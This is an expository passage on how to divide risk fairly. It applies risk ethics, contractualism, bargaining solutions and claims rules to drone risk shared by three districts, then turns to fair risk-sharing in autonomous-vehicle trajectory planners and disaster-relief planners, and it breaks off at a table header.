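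Drivers could accept the same risk from one another in return for the same freedom to drive. But this condition covers only exchanges of the same kind of risk and benefit. Suppose one person lives near a factory whose product she never uses, while someone who uses that product lives near a different factory that makes things the first person uses. Each bears a risk for the other's benefit. Hansson therefore widens the condition to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

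A society could meet this condition even if it protected its upper class and left all the dangerous work to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final version therefore requires the risk to be part of an *equitable* social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

Applying this to the districts requires knowing what their residents gain. Suppose the deliveries are worth 3 to each district per period, and residents value an accident in their district as a loss of 500. Each district's net benefit is then 3 minus its expected loss.

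| Arrangement | A | B and C, each |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest split | −1.0 | +2.5 |
| A capped at 0.6% | 0 | +2.0 |
| Equal shares | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Cheapest split, with a payment of 3.5 to A | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The cheapest split fails even without the requirement of equity, because A would be better off with no drones at all. A benefits only if its share is below 0.6%. Equal shares benefit all three districts equally, but the last arrangement is better still for everyone, including the operator, which can pay A out of its saving of 4.6 and keep 1.1. Hansson's condition therefore doesn't always favour equal exposure. A district can bear more of the risk if it gets enough in return, perhaps through cheaper deliveries or because another district hosts the landfill.

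In practice, the result depends on how much of social life counts as part of the system. If a city can count A's good schools, almost any split will look equitable. If it can count only the drones, a district that never orders anything could veto every flight. Hansson calls his criterion preliminary and accepts that it needs further specification. Its main practical effect is that an operator must give sufficient reasons for exposing a particular person to a risk, whereas ordinary risk-benefit analysis only requires the operator to show that the risk is worth taking. The expense of protecting that person doesn't seem to be a sufficient reason.

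### Whose complaint is strongest

*Contractualism*, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed it, is the view that an action should be judged by whether it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, individuals' complaints are compared one against another, and many small complaints can't add up to a large one.

The cheapest split gives district A 0.467 percentage points more risk than equal shares would. Equal shares give B and C 0.233 points more each than the cheapest split would. The total risk is the same, so the complaints of B and C would match A's if they were added together, but contractualism doesn't allow that. If each district's risk falls equally on all its residents, a resident of A has twice as strong a complaint as a resident of B or C, and contractualism favours equal shares. Customers could object to higher delivery prices, but an extra cost of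 4.6 spread over thousands of them would give each only a small complaint. The comparison changes if an accident harms a single home, because each resident's complaint then also depends on how many homes the district has.

All of this measures complaints ex ante, by the risk people face beforehand. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends this approach. The alternative is to measure complaints ex post, by what happens to people. After a crash, a family with a hole in its roof has a much stronger complaint than a customer who would have had to wait longer for shampoo. Any split that allows flights could leave some family in that position, so ex post complaints are a reason to ban the drones altogether, but they don't help to divide the risk.

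*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice as a dilemma. If contractualists accept ex post objections, they can hardly justify the risks that most public policy creates. If they consider only expected outcomes, it becomes unclear how their view differs from cost-benefit analysis. The second problem is most serious when all residents share equally in the costs, risks and benefits, because the policy with the best expected result for each resident is then also the one with the best expected total. The districts do not share equally, so ex ante contractualism and cost-benefit analysis still differ on A.

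Giving priority to those most at risk can mean preventing fewer accidents. Suppose districts A, B and C have risks of 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.25%, and the city can spend one more unit of money on safety. Spending it in A would reduce the risk there by 0.06 percentage points. Spending it in B would reduce the risk by 0.16 points and so prevent more than twice as many accidents, although B is already safer. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses the same tension in public health between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John finds that ex ante contractualism captures common intuitions in many such cases, but that it may be impossible to reconcile the theory with all of those intuitions.

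*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists also can't explain why the victims of a risky but acceptable practice are owed reasonable compensation. If the risk was so small that nobody had a decisive complaint beforehand, the person whose garage the drone hits seems to have no complaint afterwards. An ex ante contractualist could reply that residents may reject any policy that doesn't promise compensation. This reply works if the flights would be unacceptable to them without the promise, but a district that would gain from the flights anyway has less reason to insist on it.

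### Lotteries and rotation

Some goods and burdens can't be divided. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) describes two patients with an equal claim to a single donated kidney. Many people think the doctor should toss a coin. Peter Diamond used a case with the same structure against Harsanyi in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), arguing that a lottery has value because it gives both people a "fair shake".

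This conflicts with *state dominance*, an assumption in Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. Under state dominance, two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good however the world turns out. Whichever way the coin lands, one patient gets the kidney and the other doesn't, which is just as good as giving it to the first patient. State dominance therefore implies that tossing the coin is no better than giving the first patient the kidney without a toss.

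Broome suggested in 1991 that the description of an outcome should include whether the procedure was fair. Losing a fair draw is then a different outcome from being passed over, and the coin toss can be better without violating state dominance. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but note that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether this can be done without contradiction. They explore another explanation, in which chances have value in themselves. If a half chance of a kidney is worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney, giving two patients a half chance each is worth more than giving one of them the kidney for certain.

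The districts could use a lottery or take turns with the 0.8% share.

| Month | A | B | C | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 52.44 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 67.00 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 67.00 |
| Average | 0.333% | 0.333% | 0.333% | 62.15 |

Constant equal shares give every district the same average risk at a cost of 57.04. Rotation costs more because the cost is convex in the share. Lowering a district's risk from 0.333% to 0.1% costs more per unit of risk than the operator saves by raising it from 0.333% to 0.8%. Drawing lots each month has the same expected cost as rotation. If costs are convex and don't change from month to month, no rotation can cost less than always giving each district its average share.

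This fits Broome's account of why lotteries are fair, which *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* (Lazenby, 2014) describes. When the outcome cannot satisfy everyone's claims fairly, a lottery gives people a substitute. Broome weighs this substitute against fairness in the outcome, while Lazenby argues that fairness in the outcome always comes first. Neither view gives the city a reason to prefer a lottery when constant equal shares are available at a lower cost.

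Rotation is useful when the risk can't be divided. Suppose air traffic control allows only one drone corridor at a time, with a 1% risk in the district below it and none elsewhere. The districts can't face equal risk in any single month, but taking turns gives each of the three an average of 0.333%. Similarly, the two operators from earlier, who couldn't both take the short route, could use it in alternate months.

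Drawing lots once for a permanent corridor would also give each district an average risk of 0.333% before the draw, but the losing district would then face 1% every month. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes the equity of a process from the equity of the resulting deaths. Both the draw and the rotation treat the districts equally at the start. Rotation also keeps their later exposure roughly equal, although an accident would still harm only one district.

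Fairness may not justify the added risk if one route is much safer than the others. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. Similarly, if a corridor over A had a risk of 0.2% and corridors over B and C each had a risk of 1%, rotating among the three districts would raise the average total risk from 0.2% to 0.73% and cause nearly four times as many accidents.

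Past exposure can matter too. *Ex Ante Equity in Public Risk* proposes that a measure of equity should account for historical inequity. If A has spent six months at 0.8%, it needs a full year at 0.1% before its average falls to 0.333%. The operator has an incentive to delay that year, because it saves 14.56 for each month A keeps the large share.

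## Splits that stakeholders could agree on by bargaining

Districts that can't agree on a principle of fairness may still agree on a split. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies which agreement rational parties would reach, or an arbitrator should propose, given what each party would have without an agreement.

### What each district has without a deal

A *bargaining problem* consists of the outcomes that the parties could agree on and a *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that an agreement needs everyone's consent, so any party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing.

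Suppose the drone operator currently flies under three separate permits, which expose district A to a risk of 1.0%, B to 0.5% and C to 0.3%. It offers to cut the total from 1.8% to 1% if all three districts sign an agreement on how to divide that 1%. Otherwise the old permits stay in force. A deal would remove 0.8 percentage points of risk, and the districts have to agree on how to share that reduction.

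C would refuse equal exposure because it would raise C's risk from 0.3% to 0.333%. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* describes the general principle that options worse than no deal for some party should not affect the outcome, because the parties would never agree to them.

### The Nash solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He argues that they would choose the deal with the highest product of gains. For n parties, if party i has utility x_i under the deal and d_i without it, the Nash solution maximises

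(x_1 − d_1) · (x_2 − d_2) · … · (x_n − d_n).

Kıbrıs lists four conditions (*axioms*) that only this rule satisfies:

- *Pareto optimality*: no other deal would make one party better off without hurting another.
- *Symmetry*: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they all get the same.
- *Scale invariance*: measuring one party's utility in different units, or from a different zero, doesn't change the deal.
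- *Contraction independence*: removing options that the parties didn't choose doesn't change the deal. (Nash's readers often call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

We assume that each district values risk reduction linearly, so that going from 1.0% to 0.9% is worth as much to it as going from 0.2% to 0.1%. This follows from Nash's theory if residents care only about whether a drone comes down in their district, because in that theory the utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

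The axioms give the answer in two steps. If any district could receive the whole reduction of 0.8 points, the three positions would be interchangeable, and since a good deal wastes nothing, each district would get 0.267 points. In fact, B can't receive more than 0.5 points or C more than 0.3, because a risk can't fall below zero. These limits only rule out deals that the districts weren't going to choose, so by contraction independence the answer stands. The exposures are 0.733% for A, 0.233% for B and 0.033% for C. Nash's general proof uses the same two steps, after rescaling the utilities so that the problem fits inside a symmetric one.

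If C contains the hospital from the earlier example, a failure there does ten times as much harm. But the Nash solution is scale invariant, so multiplying C's utility by ten leaves it unchanged. Kıbrıs also describes an *egalitarian rule*, which gives everyone the same absolute gain. Under this rule, the hospital leaves C with less protection. Each point of reduction is now worth ten times as much to C, so C needs only a tenth as many points to gain as much as the others, and its exposure rises from 0.033% to 0.262%. Both rules divide the gains from a deal rather than protecting whoever would suffer most.

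The operator isn't a party to these talks, and the districts could agree on a split it can't deliver. If C's risk without a deal were 0.2% instead of 0.3%, the Nash solution would set C's risk at zero, which no safety margin can achieve.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Contraction independence is the most controversial of Nash's axioms. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces it with *individual monotonicity* and keeps the other three axioms, which gives a different solution for two parties. Individual monotonicity means that new options can't make a party worse off if they don't change the best outcome the other party could hope for.

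The Nash solution breaks this condition. Suppose two districts could each reduce their risk by at most 1 point. One plan gives both a reduction of 0.75, and the operator can also mix plans by alternating between them. The operator then finds a new plan that gives the first district 1 point and the second 0.7. The product of gains rises from 0.56 to 0.7, so the Nash solution switches to the new plan and the second district loses 0.05. Yet mixing the new plan with the plan that is best for the second district would give both 0.77, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution chooses this mix.

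Let a_i be the most that party i could get in any deal that leaves nobody worse off than without one. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction t of its largest possible gain,

x_i − d_i = t · (a_i − d_i),

with t as large as possible. The largest possible reductions are 0.8 points for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C. They add up to 1.6, and only 0.8 is available, so each district gets half of its largest possible reduction.

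| | Without a deal | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in A | 1.0% | 0.733% | 0.6% |
| Risk in B | 0.5% | 0.233% | 0.25% |
| Risk in C | 0.3% | 0.033% | 0.15% |
| Operator's cost | 47.9 | 53.4 | 53.4 |

The two deals cost the operator almost the same, and each costs less than 2% more than the cheapest split of the 1% risk budget, so the operator has little reason to care which one the districts choose.

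This solution is odd too, because removing an option that nobody would choose can change it. Suppose that A is so close to the depot that its risk can't fall below 0.5%. The deal at 0.6% is still possible, but A's largest possible reduction is now only 0.5 points. Each district then gets 62% of its largest possible reduction, and A ends up at 0.692%. A's residents could reasonably ask why they should accept 0.092 points more risk because of an option that nobody was going to choose. The Nash solution wouldn't change.

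With more than two parties, giving everyone an equal fraction can also leave some gains unused, as *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) notes. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, modifies the rule so the result is always efficient. This problem doesn't arise for the three districts, because equal halves use up the whole reduction.

### Whether an unjust starting point should count

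District A has the highest risk before the deal and under both solutions. The Nash solution cuts everyone's risk by the same amount, so the gap between A and B stays at 0.5 points. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution narrows it to 0.35. However, A's risk rises relative to B's, from twice as high before the deal to 3.1 times as high under the Nash solution and 2.4 times under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

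If A's risk without a deal were 0.8% instead of 1.0%, the Nash solution would give A 0.6%, and B and C would each be 0.067 percentage points worse off. Lahiri (1988), in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and A New Solution*, considers it intuitive that a party with a better disagreement point should get a better deal. This is plausible as a description of how people bargain but less attractive as a standard of fairness, because B and C benefit when someone makes A's fallback worse.

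Neither solution depends on how A came to be at 1.0%. A's residents may have accepted the risk years ago in return for money, or the operator may have put its depot there because the residents couldn't afford a lawyer. Kıbrıs notes that critics object to this feature, called *welfarism*, which means that two negotiations with the same utilities and disagreement point always have the same solution.

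The best argument for counting the starting point is that C won't sign otherwise. If the talks fail, A stays at 1.0%, so even 0.733% is an improvement for its residents. But this argument depends on C's power to refuse. Nash meant his solution to predict what bargainers would do, which Kıbrıs distinguishes from using it to recommend an outcome, as an arbitrator would. A city that can impose a split doesn't need C's agreement, so it has no obvious reason to let the old permits determine the result.

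An arbitrator could start from a different disagreement point, such as no flights at all. If the districts gain equally from deliveries and lose equally from accidents, as in the earlier example, their positions are then interchangeable, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each district an exposure of 0.333%. Changing the disagreement point lowers A's risk by 0.4 percentage points under the Nash solution, compared with 0.133 for switching from Nash to Kalai–Smorodinsky at the original disagreement point.

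Nash shows that when two parties can exchange money and both value it linearly, they profit equally from a deal. In the earlier case, moving from equal shares to the cheapest split saves the operator 4.6 and raises A's expected losses by 2.3, so the operator would pay A about 3.5.

### Dividing a budget too small for every claim

When A, B and C are operators, a share of the budget is permission to take risk, so each wants a larger one. Suppose they ask for 1.0%, 0.6% and 0.2%, a total of 1.8%, and the city allows 1%. This resembles dividing an estate that is too small to pay all the creditors. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) traces the formal study of such problems to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill, which describes cases from antiquity and the Middle Ages and the solutions people proposed at the time.

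| Rule | A | B | C | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: everyone gets the same fraction of their claim | 0.556% | 0.333% | 0.111% | 54.0 |
| Constrained equal awards: everyone gets the same amount, up to their claim | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 55.9 |
| Constrained equal losses: everyone falls short by the same amount, down to zero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0 | infinite |
| Random arrival: first come, first served, averaged over all orders | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 53.6 |

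Under constrained equal awards, the three operators receive equal amounts until C has its full 0.2%, and A and B divide the remaining 0.8% equally. Constrained equal losses instead divides the shortfall of 0.8 percentage points equally, except that no operator can lose more than it claimed. An equal loss of 0.267 points would exceed C's whole claim, so C gets nothing, and A and B each lose 0.3 points.

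The equal-losses rule suits claims that are firm commitments, such as flights an operator has already sold, because each operator then has to cancel about as much as the others. If the claims are only requests, equal awards work better because A gains nothing by asking for more than 0.4%. Under the proportional rule, an operator can get a larger share by inflating its claim.

A city that may tighten its limit later has another reason to prefer some rules over others. Suppose it divides 1% and then cuts the budget to 0.8%. It could divide the new budget using the original claims, or treat the shares it has already granted as the claims. A rule that gives the same result either way satisfies what Thomson calls *composition down*. The proportional, equal awards and equal losses rules all do so here. The *Talmud rule*, which combines equal awards and equal losses, does not. It divides the 1%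 into 0.6%, 0.3% and 0.1%, as random arrival does. After the cut, it gives A 0.4% if the city uses the original claims and 0.525% if it uses the granted shares, so the operators could then dispute which to use.

### Minimum needs

Thomson lists a property under which a claimant with a sufficiently small claim should receive nothing. This may be tolerable for debts, where the creditor is left unpaid, but it is a poor rule for risk. Every route carries some risk, so an operator with a share of zero can't fly at all. If the three fleets have to follow one joint plan, the whole plan is infeasible because C has no feasible route.

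The city can avoid this by meeting each operator's minimum need first and dividing only the rest. Thomson describes this procedure for guaranteed amounts in general. Each party receives its guaranteed amount, its claim falls by that amount, and a rule then divides what remains. Suppose A, B and C need at least 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.1% risk to operate. Meeting these needs uses half of the 1% budget and leaves claims of 0.7%, 0.5% and 0.1% on the remaining 0.5%.

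| Rule for the remainder | A | B | C | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.569% | 0.292% | 0.138% | 53.8 |
| Constrained equal awards | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 54.4 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0.65% | 0.25% | 0.1% | 53.2 |

Minimum needs are different from what Thomson calls *minimal rights*. A claimant's minimal right is whatever would be left if everyone else received their full claims. In this example it is 0.2% for A and zero for B and C, so guaranteeing minimal rights wouldn't meet C's minimum need. A planner has to find the minimum needs from the routes, as EQUIRIS does for its robots.

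No rule for dividing the remainder helps if the needs exceed the budget. Suppose the operators need at least 0.6%, 0.4% and 0.2%, a total of 1.2% against a budget of 1%. Giving each operator five sixths of its need would ground all three. The city can raise the limit, or lower the needs by requiring safer drones or easier routes. Otherwise, at least one operator has to stay on the ground at any given time. Any two of them fit within 1%, so they could take turns, with each flying two months out of three. An operator that needed more than 1% by itself couldn't fly even in turns.

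### General bounds on the price of fairness

All these costs depend on the example's formula. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, look for limits that hold for a broad class of problems. They define the price of fairness as

(highest total utility − total utility under the fair allocation) / highest total utility.

They consider two kinds of fair allocation. *Proportional fairness* extends the Nash solution to many parties and maximises the product of their utilities. *Max-min fairness* extends the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. It measures each party's utility as a fraction of the most that party could get, makes the lowest fraction as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that with n parties the price of fairness is at most

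1 − (2√n − 1)/n under proportional fairness, and

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min fairness.

| Parties | Proportional fairness | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 66.9% |

The proof assumes that every party has the same positive maximum utility. It also assumes that the set of achievable utilities is compact (bounded and including its boundary) and convex (any average of two achievable outcomes is also achievable).

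Such losses arise, for example, when three data flows share a network with two links. Each link can carry one unit. Two of the flows use one link each, and the third needs both. The highest total is 2, which leaves nothing for the third flow. Max-min fairness gives each flow half a unit, for a total of 1.5, so the loss is 25%, which equals the bound. Proportional fairness gives the short flows two thirds each and the long flow one third, so the loss is 16.7%. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* proves that this is the worst case for three parties under proportional fairness, slightly below the earlier bound of 17.9%.

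Suppose again that the city gives each drone operator a small free share, here 0.1%, and counts their savings from the remaining 0.7% as utility. The largest possible total saving is 16.6, all of it for A. Both kinds of fairness lead to equal thirds, which save 12.0 in total, so the price of fairness is 28%. This exceeds the limits for three parties because the operators' maximum utilities are unequal: A could save up to 16.6, but B and C only 2.1 each. Bertsimas and colleagues give a weaker bound for such cases, which is 69% here for max-min fairness.

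The 4.6 behind this 28% loss raised the total cost by only 8.8%. The bounds are therefore a poor guide to how much a fair split adds to an operator's bill. The result also depends on how the city compares savings between operators. If it scaled each operator's savings to a maximum of 1, equal thirds would have the highest total and the price of fairness would be zero.

Convexity matters most when shares below a certain size are useless. In an example from Bertsimas and colleagues, a planner can either give everything to one of two parties, who then gets a utility of 1, or split it so that each gets a tiny utility ε. The fair split loses 1 − 2ε, which is nearly all of the total utility. Similarly, if two operators share a 1% risk budget and each needs 0.6% to fly, equal shares of 0.5% would ground them both. If they take turns, each flies half the time, and the average total utility is the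 same as if one flew all the time.

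## What happens when planners are built to share risk fairly

Some researchers have built rules for sharing risk into working planners and measured the results in simulation, for self-driving cars and for disaster relief.

A self-driving car constantly distributes risk among people on the road. Moving over to give a cyclist more room makes the cyclist safer, but it brings the car closer to oncoming traffic and puts its own passengers at more risk. In 2019 the European Commission set up an expert group to advise on the ethics of such vehicles. The group's report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* by Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), makes 20 recommendations. One is to redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users. Another, as worded in AIhub's *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2020), is to manage dilemmas "by principles of risk distribution and shared ethical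 principles". The summary in Robohub's *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles* also requires any gains in safety to come with a fair distribution of risk. On this view, a manufacturer can't justify a car that endangers cyclists just by showing that it prevents accidents overall. As worded, these recommendations contain no formula for distributing risk, so engineers still have to choose one.

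### A planner that counts everyone's risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, present a planner that is meant to follow the EU recommendations. It works in four steps:

1. Generate many possible trajectories, and calculate a risk for every road user under each one.
2. Sort the trajectories into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
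3. Calculate a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that contains any.
4. Follow the cheapest trajectory for one time step, then plan again.

A road user's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm, R = p · H. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm is a number between 0 and 1, based on the estimated chance of a serious injury in US crash records. It ignores age, gender and damage to property, and depends heavily on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

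Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 10 metres per second hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is crossing at 5 metres per second. The cyclist's velocity changes by 10.5 metres per second and the car's by only 0.6. The planner converts this into harm with

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)),

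where c₀ and c₁ are constants fitted to the crash records, and c_area depends on the point of impact. People inside vehicles and people outside them have separate fits.

The risk changes from moment to moment along a trajectory, and the planner keeps only the highest value. Unlike the sum in Boole's inequality, this maximum can understate the risk of the whole trajectory. If the car spends a long time beside a cyclist, the total risk may be well above the risk at the worst moment.

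The maximum acceptable risk can rule out a manoeuvre, such as overtaking a cyclist when the car could wait behind. It isn't an absolute limit, however. If every trajectory exceeds it, the planner still has to choose one, and it then ignores comfort and travel time and considers only risk. Otherwise it minimises the sum of the costs of risk, discomfort and delay. The cost of risk is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R,

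where the w's are weights and the other terms, for n road users, are:

- *Total risk*: J_B = (R_1 + … + R_n) / n.
- *Inequality*: J_E is the average of |R_i − R_j| over all pairs of road users.
- *Greatest harm*: J_M = (the largest H_i)^γ, with γ at least 1.
- *Responsibility*: J_R = r_1 R_1 + … + r_n R_n, where r_i is between 0 and 1 and is higher for people who cause the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

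The preprint repeats J_B where J_R belongs. As written, the two total-risk terms would cancel, and total risk would no longer affect the planner's choices. The responsibility term also needs a correction. Geisslinger and colleagues give it the same weight as total risk so that the planner never gains by endangering a responsible person, but they divide only the total by n. With five road users and r_i = 0.5, one person's risk adds 0.2 · R_i through the first term and subtracts 0.5 · R_i through the last, so the planner would favor trajectories that raise that person's risk. Dividing J_R by n as well fixes this.

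### When the principles disagree

The terms can favour different actions. In this invented example, a car can pass close to a cyclist or swing wide towards an empty parked lorry.

| | Pass close to the cyclist | Swing wide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car's passenger | 1 in 100,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 5 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Average risk, J_B | 3 in 100,000 | 3.5 in 100,000 |
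| Inequality, J_E | 4 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Greatest harm if a collision happens | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The close pass has the lower average risk, while the wide one spreads risk more equally. With equal weights on these two terms alone, the car would pass wide. But the greatest-harm term ignores probability, so it is on a very different scale. Even with γ = 10, it is about 10 in 100,000 for the close pass and 605 in 100,000 for the wide one. With equal weights on all three terms, the car passes close to the cyclist and the inequality term doesn't affect the choice, so equal weights don't give the principles equal influence.

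Geisslinger and colleagues call the greatest-harm term the maximin principle, after Rawls, but it differs from the maximin rule for the districts, which protects whoever faces the highest risk. Kirchmair and Paulo criticise the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to a later paper's summary, they object that it takes some of the principles out of context and that these may directly oppose each other in some situations. The weights are there to settle such conflicts, so conflict alone isn't a decisive objection, but somebody has to choose the weights with care. Geisslinger and colleagues leave that choice, along with the maximum acceptable risk, to a future social consensus.

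### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested three planners in 2,000 scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. The *ethical* planner weighted its principles equally. The *selfish* planner minimised the risk to its own car, and the *standard* planner ignored risk. The simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the test left out the responsibility term.

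Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison uses the 100 highest values for each group. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one, and other road users to significantly less. Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users gained most, and their gain was larger than the car's loss. They still faced a higher risk than the car, because a collision harms them more. Geisslinger and colleagues take the EU group to demand a similar level of protection for vulnerable road users, so the ethical planner came closer to meeting that demand but did not meet it.

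The harm in simulated accidents supports this result less clearly, because harm to road users outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to unavoidable errors in the risk model and to the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but the risk values are supposed to predict harm, so the evidence that cyclists are safer comes largely from the planner's own estimates.

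The test also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fairness. IEAI's *Autonomous driving*, a summary from the Munich institute involved in the work, emphasises that cyclists face higher risks under the selfish planner. But the test didn't include a planner that minimised everyone's total risk with no term for inequality, which would also take cyclists into account. The analysis also leaves out travel time and comfort, so passengers may have lost some of those as well as a little safety.

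### Why this isn't a risk budget

A planner that weighs risks against other costs has no fixed total risk to divide. Suppose the drone operator used such a planner for districts A, B and C. It would minimise the cost of protecting the districts, plus 3,000 times their average risk, plus a second weight times the average difference between their risks. With three districts, a weight of 3,000 on the average puts a penalty of 1,000 on each district's risk, which matches the price of risk under the 1% budget.

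| Weight on inequality | Cost of protecting the districts | Risk in A | Risk in B and in C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal | 0.8% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,500 | Normal | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | Normal | 0.333% | 0.333% | 1% |
| 3,000 | Doubled, as in bad weather | 0.667% | 0.667% | 2% |

The planner finds the cheapest split when inequality has no weight and equal shares when it has enough weight. But changing the weight also changes the total risk. When bad weather makes safety twice as expensive, the planner allows twice as much risk, whereas an operator with a 1% budget would have to pay more or cancel flights. With three districts, a cap of 0.5% on each would limit the total to 1.5%, but the total would still depend on the number of districts.

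Geisslinger and colleagues' cap applies to each planned manoeuvre, so it doesn't limit the risk over a whole journey. Because it caps probability multiplied by harm, a 1% chance of a collision with harm 0.1 counts the same as a 0.1% chance of one with harm 1. This lets the planner take severity into account, but it means nobody can promise the cyclist a maximum probability of collision, even for one manoeuvre.

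### Risk from someone else's point of view

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that a planner can minimise risk as estimated by its own car and still increase the risk from another road user's perspective. This can happen because the same collision can be much worse for one party, or because the parties have different information. For example, when a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its planner has the car's intended path, but the other driver may not even know the car is there. Tolksdorf and colleagues say that Geisslinger's planner accounts for neither difference. They seem right about information but not about severity, because that planner's harm formula distinguishes a cyclist from a car.

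Their own planner calculates two risks for each pair consisting of the car and another road user, one from each side. It can then minimise one of three costs:

- *egoistic*: the average risk from the car's perspective;
- *altruistic*: the average risk from the other road users' perspectives;
- *collective*: the average of the egoistic and altruistic costs.

In each case the planner also tries to stay close to an intended path and speed. The researchers ran it in 683 scenarios, with other road users having low, moderate or high uncertainty about what the car would do. Each scenario therefore needed seven runs: one egoistic, three altruistic and three collective.

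Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered each other road user's risk by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages have different baselines, so they don't by themselves show that total risk fell. On a separate measure of total risk, the collective planner matched or beat the egoistic one. The altruistic planner did worst because it put the car at significant risk while often reducing others' risk little further.

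The study also measured how far the car got.

| Scenarios | Number | Egoistic | Collective | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junctions | 547 | 52.3 m | 51.7–52.0 m | 46.4–51.2 m |
| Merging traffic | 71 | 92.6 m | 91.6–94.2 m | 91.0–99.7 m |
| US highway | 65 | 109.0 m | 108.2–109.5 m | 101.4–110.0 m |

The ranges cover the three levels of uncertainty. The collective planner never lost much more than 1% of the distance, and when merging it sometimes travelled further than the egoistic one. It took a narrow gap when other drivers could predict the car well, and otherwise slowed down and waited for a larger one. At T-junctions, the altruistic planner lost up to 11% of the distance.

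These results are encouraging, but they don't mean 22% fewer accidents. The car estimates everyone's risk, including the risk as other people would see it. Models of how other drivers predict what a car will do are at an early stage, so the researchers set the uncertainty by hand and gave everyone in a scenario the same level. The simulated drivers also don't react to the car, so their uncertainty can't cause a collision. Some of the improvement may therefore be less alarm among other drivers, which is worth having but wouldn't count in a risk budget for accidents.

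The same problem affects any split that one party calculates from its own model. Suppose the drone company plans for equal shares of 0.333%, but A's engineers, who know about the gusts between its tower blocks, estimate A's risk under that plan at 0.6%. On their estimate, the split is unequal and the bound on the total is 1.27% instead of 1%. To bring their estimate down to 0.333%, the company would have to lower its own estimate for A to 0.185%, if the two estimates stay in proportion. This would add 4.7 to its costs, slightly more than moving from the cheapest split to equal shares.

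It would take many years of operation to find out whose figure is right. With monthly periods, A would have one accident every 25 years on average by the company's figure, and one every 14 years by the engineers'.

### Sharing out relief supplies

In disaster relief, planners can sometimes divide risk much more equally at almost no extra cost. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (Almen and Dentcheva, 2025) models five depots that share 25 units of supplies. The planner stocks the depots before a disaster strikes at a random place. Afterwards the depots can send supplies to one another, and each one bears costs for shipping, unused stock and shortages. A depot's risk is its average cost plus half the average amount by which its cost exceeds that average.

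One version of the planner minimises the average risk across the depots. The other adds a penalty equal to half the average amount by which depots' risks exceed that average. Almen and Dentcheva ran both versions with 10, 50 and 100 disaster scenarios.

| Scenarios | Version | Highest depot risk | Lowest depot risk | Average |
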